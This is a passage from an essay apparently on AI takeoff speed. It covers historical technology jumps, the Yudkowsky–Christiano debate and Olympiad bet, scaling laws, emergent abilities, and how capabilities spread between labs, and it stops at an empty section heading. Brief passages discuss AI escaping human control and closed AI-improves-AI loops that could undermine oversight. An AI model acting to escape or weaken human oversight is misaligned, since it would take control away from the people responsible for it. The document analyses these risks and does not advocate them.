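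The altitude records, which AI Impacts (2015) tabulated, show how this works. In 1918 a shell from the Paris Gun, a German siege weapon, reached 42,300 metres. In 1942 a V-2 rocket reached 85,000 metres, a gain of 42,700 metres in 24 years. AI Impacts counted this as a jump of 120 years, which implies that earlier records had been rising by about 297 metres a year:

42,700 ÷ 297 − 24 ≈ 120 years

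Two years later another V-2 reached 174,600 metres. This gain was more than twice as large as the first V-2's, but AI Impacts counted it as only 11 years of progress, because the Paris Gun and the first V-2 had by then set a much steeper trend. On the old trend, it would have counted as about 300 years.

Across all the trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress, 39 of them worth a century or more. Many of these might come from patchy data or a badly chosen trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists only ten events that produced a jump of at least a century that clearly broke from a well-established trend, and another five that produced clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 started the deep-learning boom, is not on the list of large jumps.

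About 32% of the trends had at least one jump that was both large and robust. This overstates the base rate, because AI Impacts mostly investigated cases that already looked abrupt. A participant in a later online discussion went through 50 technologies that were not selected for looking abrupt, and judged that 12 (24%) had seen a big discontinuity. If a stricter investigation confirmed a third of those, the rate would be 8% over a technology's whole history. If the histories cover a century on average, the chance of a large jump in a given decade would be below 1%.

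Such figures make a large jump in AI unlikely unless there is some particular reason to expect one. But they depend on what people choose to measure. The Paris Gun's shell rose about six times as high as the previous record, a jump of 227 years, but the gun was a military failure. Its designers had greatly improved one feature of a weapon without making it much better at winning wars. Similarly, people may suddenly burn much more petroleum when they adopt oil heating, though their ability to heat a house hardly changes. Many recorded jumps are of this kind, which fits Christiano's view that the things people pay for improve gradually. This pattern is less reassuring if one feature matters more than the rest, as skill at AI research might.

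Some jumps occur when a technology first becomes good enough to compete. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic non-stop was far faster than any ship, so the record time for the crossing fell abruptly. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly far enough. AI's economic value could likewise stay low while AI improved, then rise suddenly once AI could do a whole job without help.

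Gaps in old data can also look like jumps in progress. Two inventions for cleaning cotton, in 1747 and 1788, each look like more than a thousand years of progress, but AI Impacts suspects that this is only because so little is known about earlier machines.

Ngo questioned whether most of these technologies resemble AI. AI relies directly on computing power, which keeps getting exponentially cheaper. More computing power might make up for a lack of good ideas and so smooth out progress. But if it makes each idea more valuable, an idea that researchers overlook for ten years will cause a bigger jump when someone finds it. Ngo leaned towards the second possibility for modern machine learning and thought a better comparison would be fields that depend on DNA sequencing, another input whose price has fallen sharply.

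### Innovation or industry?

By 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought history supported his view. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, cars, solar panels and nearly everything else. He argued that new inventions start out small and not very useful, and that by the time they matter they have become industries in which many people compete. Yudkowsky thought great advances often came from odd prototypes on the edge of a large field. Plenty of companies were investing in better software in 2015, but no other medium-sized team was building anything like AlphaGo. He thought somebody might spend a billion dollars on the right path to powerful AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it.

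They disagreed even about how surprising AlphaGo had been. Christiano estimated this much as AI Impacts would. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and the later AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points better than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took roughly five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. Part of the gain came from more powerful hardware, and games a program plays against itself tend to exaggerate its rating. After allowing for this, his best guess was about ten years ahead, twice his first estimate. That is just large enough for AI Impacts to call it a moderate jump.

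Christiano did not regard this as a problem for his view. He expected jumps where few people were working, and individual programmers had held the record in Go until DeepMind put a large team on it. Yudkowsky suspected him of choosing a measure that made the past look orderly. Yudkowsky didn't remember anyone in AI announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that a program was about to beat professionals and then the world champion. Christiano's figures for earlier Go programs did come from before AlphaGo, so someone could have extrapolated from them, but that is weaker evidence of predictability than an actual forecast would have been.

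Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, the sizes of industries, wages and the revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, but he and Yudkowsky had trouble agreeing on terms. Yudkowsky's confident predictions were about the very end, when nobody would be alive to collect on a bet. For the next few years, he would usually have extrapolated the same trends as Christiano or asked the same skilled forecasters. He expected some trends to break upwards but could not say which, and he admitted that in 2015 he could not have named Go as one of them. He would have preferred insurance against a portfolio of trends breaking, but they never settled on a price.

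Christiano and colleagues did identify some signs to watch for. Yudkowsky said an outside observer should start to favour Christiano's view if spending on single AI projects passed $50 billion. He thought spending of $10 trillion on one project would be about twenty times likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano said it would count against his view if performance suddenly departed from its usual relation to model size, or if AI looked very clever but added little economic value. Yudkowsky also expected AI to go from beginner to better than any human in less and less time from one task to the next. They could not bet on this either, because Christiano expected shorter times too.

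### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear disagreement, over when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest of the contest's six problems. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold.

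In July 2025 two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The programmer Simon Willison recorded that an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42, and his *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* reports the same score for Google's Gemini Deep Think. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which the organisers design to be the hardest. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

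Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed to score the bet in bits of "epistemic credit", and Yudkowsky's win was small by that measure. He earned one bit, because he had thought an AI gold twice as likely as Christiano had. On this evidence alone, an observer who had trusted them equally would now favour Yudkowsky two to one. When a reader called this excessive, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update much less, since neither of them had thought about the question for long. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

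Christiano had also written that a win might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and the choices of particular groups mattered more than the steady growth of models. He said he would change his estimate less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, and both conditions held in 2025.

Yet he also explained why the bet hardly tested his main argument. In 2021 there was almost no trend in Olympiad performance to extrapolate, and few people had put money into automated theorem proving. His view allows for jumps in such a field. A gold medal also depends on which problems come up. One reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that a program good at geometry and routine algebra might do very well in a lucky year without being able to solve the hardest problems.

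The bet was about when AI would win a gold medal, which could happen early through fast but smooth progress. Google's systems had already reached silver-medal standard in July 2024. A few days before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that the baseline was already high and that some results would attract more attention than they deserved. Yudkowsky was closer on the date of the gold medal, but a slightly weaker system came first, as Christiano's argument predicts.

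## Smooth scaling and sudden skills, 2020–2025

By the time Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on their Olympiad bet, the best evidence for steady progress came from training language models. A model's loss, its error at predicting text, falls along a simple curve as developers add parameters, text and computation. Developers can use this curve to forecast a model's loss before training it, but predicting which skills the model will have at that loss is much harder.

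### The power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Given enough text and training time, a model's loss L depended on its number of parameters N:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

In a *power law* like this one, multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, whether the model starts with a million or a billion. The loss follows laws of the same form for the amount of text and computation, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times as much computation. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few percent when the ratio of width to depth changed fortyfold.

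Some of these trends held for more than seven orders of magnitude, but Kaplan and colleagues expected them to break down. Their recipe for using computation efficiently added text so slowly that, at around 10,000 petaflop-days, the loss predicted from computation would fall below the lowest loss predicted to be possible with that much text. (A petaflop-day is the computation done in a day at a quadrillion operations per second.) They thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten. GPT-3, which OpenAI finished the same year, used about 3,600 petaflop-days, based on a figure in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

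The contradiction came partly from a bad recipe. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and wrote the loss as a sum:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is fully predictable.
- A ÷ N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
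- B ÷ D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number D of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more text. With ten times the computation, Kaplan's recipe makes the model 5.5 times larger and uses 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but was trained on more than four times as much text, using about the same computation.

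| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The formula predicts losses only 0.03 apart for the two models, yet Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher. The formula also predicts that a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the computation. Kaplan's recipe had in effect left a small overhang, which developers could use up as soon as someone noticed the mistake.

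The table uses corrected constants because the original ones were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data from a published graph and found that Hoffmann's formula didn't fit them. The fitting software had stopped too early, and the published results had been rounded too much. The published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla itself used.

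### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that training, and the prediction was accurate. Few technologies allow an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude to be checked like this, and it remains the best single piece of evidence that scaling is predictable.

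OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's programming skill, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for nearly all the groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

The method only works on problems that every small model can solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It can therefore forecast improvement in a skill that small models already have to a slight degree, but not the appearance of a skill they lack. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict. One example was judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

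### Conditions and limits

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a scaling law exists even for models of 4 million parameters, but is easy to miss. They varied the settings that developers choose before training, such as how far each step changes the model. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. The smooth curve therefore describes well-tuned models, and if a developer spends more without tuning carefully, the resulting models may not follow it. Even in a well-tuned series, small errors compound when someone extrapolates the loss to much larger models.

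Kaplan and colleagues had admitted that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust their scaling laws. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) supplied part of one in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predicted the scaling exponent for text from two properties of the language: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier it becomes to guess the next token as the preceding passage gets longer. The predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of text. The theory covers only models limited mainly by data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the data rather than universal theorems.

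Pretraining is also now only one part of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that gains from reinforcement learning were roughly proportional to the logarithm of the computation used, over the range measured. A model's pretraining loss predicted its performance at the start of reinforcement learning well, but was less reliable for predicting how quickly it then improved.

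A scaling law also doesn't predict when a model will reach a given loss. It relates loss to computation for a given training method, so a forecaster still has to guess how much computation developers will buy and how fast their methods will improve. The loss of OpenAI's models could therefore start falling much faster in 2026 without contradicting any scaling law.

### Skills that appear suddenly

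Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smoothly falling loss might hide large changes in what models can do. They compared it to economic growth, which looks smooth in total but doesn't show the particular inventions behind it.

This can happen because loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose a skill affects one token in every thousand, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1. The probability the model assigns to the right token then rises from about 5% to 90%, but its average loss falls by only 0.003, too little to notice on a graph.

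Wei, Tay and colleagues collected apparent cases of sudden jumps in ability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Typically, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and beyond that size scores climb steeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised programming as examples of emergent abilities.

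Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts their point that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a leap. When they plotted the same results on continuous measures, many of the leaps disappeared.

A task with 20 steps shows the effect. If one mistake ruins the whole task and mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the twentieth power:

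| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 98% |

When a model's accuracy on each step edges up from 0.90 to 0.99, its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from about 12% to about 82%. On 100-step tasks, the same improvement raises it from almost nothing to 37%. Someone who counts only finished tasks therefore sees a much larger jump than someone who tracks each step. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that the jump looks even more sudden if researchers have tested only a few sizes of model. In practice, an agent that catches and corrects its own mistakes will do better than these figures.

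OpenAI used the same insight in its forecast for HumanEval. It extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate, which changes gradually even while the pass rate itself rises sharply.

This reply makes sudden skills more predictable, but not less sudden for the people they affect. A customer pays for finished work, and a break-in fails even if it gets as far as the nineteenth step. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on one measure and rises smoothly on another. For a take-off, it matters more which measure tracks the consequences. The example also weakens Christiano's premise that an AI slightly worse than a very powerful one would have almost as large an effect. An AI that is 90% accurate per step is only slightly worse than one that is 99% accurate, but it is much less useful on long tasks.

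Forecasters can predict such a jump only if they already know which steps the task involves and can measure them in weak models. That is easy for long multiplication, but it is much less clear which steps are involved in having a good research idea.

### Jumps that survive a better measure

Some jumps remain even on continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested models at successive stages of training on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. They scored the answers by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the right answer, and by the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the truth. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain threshold.

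Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. This evidence ties skills to loss more closely than the emergence debate had suggested. But forecasters can learn the loss at which a skill appears only after some model has reached it.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. The way the task is scored cannot explain this threshold. The result shows that real thresholds exist, but not how many of the skills people care about have one.

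*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Some of the other 28 showed sudden jumps. On others, larger models did worse, or scores rose and then fell, and several tests were too noisy or showed no trend.

Part of this disorder comes from the experiments rather than the models. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one research group's results but followed a clean law when another group used a different number of answer choices. Scores on a reading test seemed to have no trend until researchers looked at models with a wider range of losses. The 39% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much of AI progress is predictable, but it shows that forecasters cannot assume a smooth curve for any given skill.

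*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the evidence up to late 2026 and concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions inside networks during a single training run, but they still don't know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in how the model works. The word "emergent" is not much help because, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes, people would never have seen these abilities appear if they had only trained large models.

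A broad index that averages dozens of skills can rise smoothly even if each skill arrives abruptly, provided they arrive at different times. The smooth trend is good evidence about AI progress as a whole but weak evidence about any one skill, including skill at AI research.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a different reason to expect gradual change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue against the view of AI as a potential superintelligence, a separate species that might escape human control.

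They divide the progress of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limits. Somebody has to design the product, regulators may have to approve it, and organisations have to change how they work. On this view, even a sudden gain in capability would reach the economy slowly.

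This argument is about adoption, so it would hold even if every jump in the previous section were real. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They were also surprised that their original essay gained followers when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, and asked how good anyone's evidence could be if one product release changed their view of where AI was heading.

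Slow adoption does not guarantee a slow take-off, though. As Davidson observed, AI developers can use their own systems immediately, so most of the barriers that slow adoption elsewhere don't apply inside their laboratories.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but thought AI's dangers called for extraordinary government action. They agreed that criminals don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but said their argument about misuse had always depended on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how much governments invest in making society more resilient, and never on slow diffusion.

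They have also accepted some newer evidence about what AI can do. When Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916, they objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. But they still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of tasks with little or no help. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that the pair have also co-written a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind. The 20-step example shows why a small shortfall in reliability can make an otherwise capable agent useless.

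In September 2026 Narayanan addressed the possibility of fast progress inside laboratories more directly, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its own work AI was doing. He pointed to software companies, many of which now have AI write nearly all their code. They still need programmers, they release software only moderately faster, and the benefits for users are unclear. He expects the same in other cognitive work. He thinks people will hand over every task they can specify and keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. He therefore expects no discontinuity even if AI automates 100% of tasks.

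The software precedent supports his view of adoption but is weaker evidence about AI research. Users have to notice and want a better app, whereas a laboratory can immediately measure whether a change has improved its next model. His point about the work between tasks also applies to laboratories, where the disagreement is about how long people will be needed to do that work.

Narayanan himself accepts that his view could fail on this point. He thinks people can stay in control as long as they oversee the research process at enough points, but that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without them, could undermine that control. He would rather governments regulate such loops than limit computing power. He also thinks that even a closed loop would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, because the remaining bottlenecks would lie outside the AI system.

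## How advances spread between laboratories, 2020–2026

Even if the best models improve smoothly, one laboratory might still go through a take-off alone, depending on how quickly its rivals obtain whatever put it ahead. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky could only guess how quickly that would happen. Since 2020 there have been enough cases to study, starting with OpenAI's GPT-3.

### The followers of GPT-3

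OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the model's weights (its trained parameters). In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced who had built similar models since then. He counted language models of the same general kind trained with at least 10²³ operations, about a third of GPT-3's total.

The South Korean company Naver was the first to announce a model like GPT-3, presenting HyperCLOVA a year after OpenAI's paper. Cottier found nine such models by May 2022. That month, 23 months after the paper, Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 deliberately. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on the 14 benchmarks they shared, but Cottier later added that it was very likely much worse overall, so a full replication took longer.

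Publication dates can make the lag between laboratories look longer or shorter than it was. DeepMind published Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, but it had finished training the model a year earlier, in December 2020. OpenAI had also waited before announcing GPT-3. Cottier tentatively guesses that the wait was seven months, which would mean the two models were finished about 14 months apart.

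The main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was computing power. Cottier estimated that it made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries for such a project. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried and failed because it could not get enough chips. Image generators seem to have spread faster, probably partly because they cost less to train. Training Stable Diffusion, a rival to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, took about a sixth of the computation used for GPT-3 and ran on much more cost-effective chips.

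Followers also needed engineers who could train one model across many chips, and only teams of ten or more people succeeded. The GPT-3 paper described the model's design and size and, most importantly, showed that making a language model this large was worth the money, but it did not include the software OpenAI had used to train it. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia partly met this need with a free toolkit, Megatron-LM, which Meta and several others used. Cottier calls this process a "diffusion cascade", in which people release tools, data and smaller models that together make a secret model easier to reproduce.

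Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3. Most of the saving came from newer chips, which did up to six times as much work for a similar price. So a follower who waits for cheaper hardware can save a lot of money without learning anything from the leader.

Cottier also examined how much the publication of GPT-3 helped its followers. GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than past trends in training computation suggested. He estimated that without the papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, nobody else would have made the same discovery for another six months, and that news of GPT-3 sped up work at DeepMind and Google by about six months. His 90% interval for each of these six-month estimates is one to 18 months.

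If publication speeds up rivals, a developer can slow them down by waiting. Cottier thought OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier, and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly out of concern about how others might use the models. But GPT-3 drew attention less through its paper than through what people did with the model. Web searches for it stayed very low for six weeks after the paper came out, then rose sharply in July 2020 when early users showed it writing working code.

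### Weights, staff, talk and theft

Someone who downloads a model's weights can use all of its capabilities without paying to train it. Cottier estimated that a day of running BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, would cost $240 and could produce 150 million English words. But the weights don't come with the training data, the software or the results of failed experiments, so they help much less with building the next model. Access can also be restricted, as when Meta limited OPT-175B's weights to researchers who applied for them.

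People who change jobs take practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong, but they have to leave the chips, code and data behind. Several of GPT-3's creators left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. One reader of Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had a model as good as GPT-3 within about six months, much sooner than Meta, which had more money but not the same people.

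Information also spreads when researchers talk. A journalist seems to have described the image generator DALL-E, or an early version of it, 11 months before OpenAI announced it. Listeners rarely learn enough to copy a method, but they may learn which direction is worth trying and which rivals are already trying it.

Cottier knew of no case in which anyone had stolen or leaked a model like GPT-3, and two security specialists at Anthropic could not think of one either. This is weak evidence, because a theft can go undetected. Thieves who copied a model's weights would get what people get by downloading an open model, without waiting for a release. If they also copied the training code, they would get much of the knowledge that staff take with them when they change laboratories. Cottier expected theft to become more tempting as models improved and more companies kept them closed.

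### Copying from a demonstration

Rivals can sometimes reproduce an advance after seeing little more than its results. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months of its appearance in late 2020. They knew the design in outline, but not the details of the network or how DeepMind had trained it. The team published its program, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published those details.

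RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match the real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much computation, so the difference in method may not explain the whole difference in scores. Even so, academics working without the details of DeepMind's method had closed most of a gap that had astonished their field.

OpenAI announced the first step-by-step reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about how it had trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, and several other laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

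Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had its own version of o1 working about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement, so the gap may have been longer than two weeks. Other laboratories may also have been working on similar ideas already. But once one laboratory shows that an idea works, others can stop dividing their people and chips between several ideas and put them all on that one. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners supposedly began to manage once one man had shown it was possible.

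### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

Followers did well after AlphaFold 2 and o1, but these cases may give too optimistic a picture. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI asked whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or training on the output of the leader's models. Any of these can close the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that doubles everyone's training efficiency leaves the leader with the same tenfold advantage.

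Richer laboratories probably have an advantage in inventing new methods. Most of the computing power at AI companies goes into experiments, so a laboratory with less computing power can test fewer ideas. Some methods also save more computing power at larger scale. The richer companies pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, and they produced scaling laws, reasoning models and most of the other big innovations. However, scarcity does push smaller laboratories towards efficient methods, and a failed risky experiment costs them less than it costs a company with enormous training runs.

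Copying helps both large and small laboratories. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies, but also from universities to the largest companies, and big laboratories read the papers that small ones publish. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, in other industries, a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. That benefit seems far too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

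A laboratory that copies an advance also has to train a new model. Epoch AI points out that even if a follower understood the leader's method on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months for the training run, while the leader kept advancing. In practice, the follower must first find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend far more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't saved them much research.

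Distillation looks more promising, because a better model can supply training examples that would be slow and expensive to produce any other way. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or four billion tokens, to pass some of R1's abilities to smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives their scores on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school pupils; MATH, which has somewhat easier contest problems; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

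| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched R1 on MATH but scored between a quarter and a third lower than R1 on the other two tests. For this reason, Epoch AI distrusts the very large efficiency gains that distillation shows on single benchmarks. Based on broader sets of tests, it thinks distillation might make training several times as efficient. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of that project, so the gain from distillation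 alone was probably smaller.

Suppose a laboratory has 10% of the leader's effective compute, and distillation makes its training four times as efficient without helping the leader. The laboratory then has 40% of the leader's effective compute, which still leaves it behind. Epoch AI similarly concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several times over but probably does not close it.

A laboratory can fairly easily collect a rival model's output to train its own model on. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least ten million exchanges with Claude, perhaps 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. But a model trained this way may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. To reason well across many kinds of task, it still seems to need its own large-scale reinforcement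 learning, in which it learns by trial and error. A follower therefore has to build much of the same training infrastructure as the leader.

Epoch AI admits that its evidence is thin. Some of its examples measure savings in data and others savings in model size, and neither converts easily into computing power. Epoch AI doesn't rule out another breakthrough like reasoning models that would let a poorer laboratory catch up. But the gap might also grow, it says, because the leaders can run more copies of the best AI to help with their research. If that help becomes important, the number of chips a company has will affect how fast it finds new methods as well as how large a model it can train.

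### Secrecy

All of this depends on followers being able to see or use what the leader has built, and companies have become more guarded. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024. The company later backed away from that policy, then said it would "eventually" release open versions of its next models. Baidu, by contrast, had been committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly after R1's success.

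Companies can also publish their results while hiding how they got them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, most of them full solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that OpenAI included the prompts for only ten, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. Mathematicians can use all the proofs, but a rival laboratory learns little about how to build the model that found them.

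The strictest form of secrecy is not to release a model. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, and some of the most striking results of 2026 came from internal models. Rivals then have to work from the news that something is possible, and a case from September 2026 suggests that such news can help them considerably.

### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, was whether their solutions can break down, with a quantity such as speed becoming infinite. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had worked on a related problem for most of a year with help from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They had a breakthrough in mid-August 2026.

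On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set a large team of AI agents to work on all the ones still open. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents solved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours, and another 17 hours of work turned the proof into a form a computer could check. The output for the whole effort would have cost about $15 million at the public prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

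Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, explains that a false rumour had spread that Anthropic's AI had solved the problem, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved only part of it. The rumour led OpenAI's researchers to think it might be a good time to spend millions of dollars looking for a complete proof, but they learned nothing about such a proof from their rivals, who had none. OpenAI's internal model had also just become much better, which gave the researchers another reason to try.

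Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had received more than a rumour about his work with Alpöge, because the two had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work, and that the proofs differed significantly. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from their sessions had helped to improve its models, but couldn't rule it out. If customers' work ends up in training data, a laboratory can learn from a rival's employees when they use its products.

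Willison compares the episode to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw is now enough for someone to set agents looking for it. In both fields the searchers can check an answer when they find it. A rumour about a better way to train models is harder to use, because testing each candidate takes a lot of computing power.

### Rival proofs

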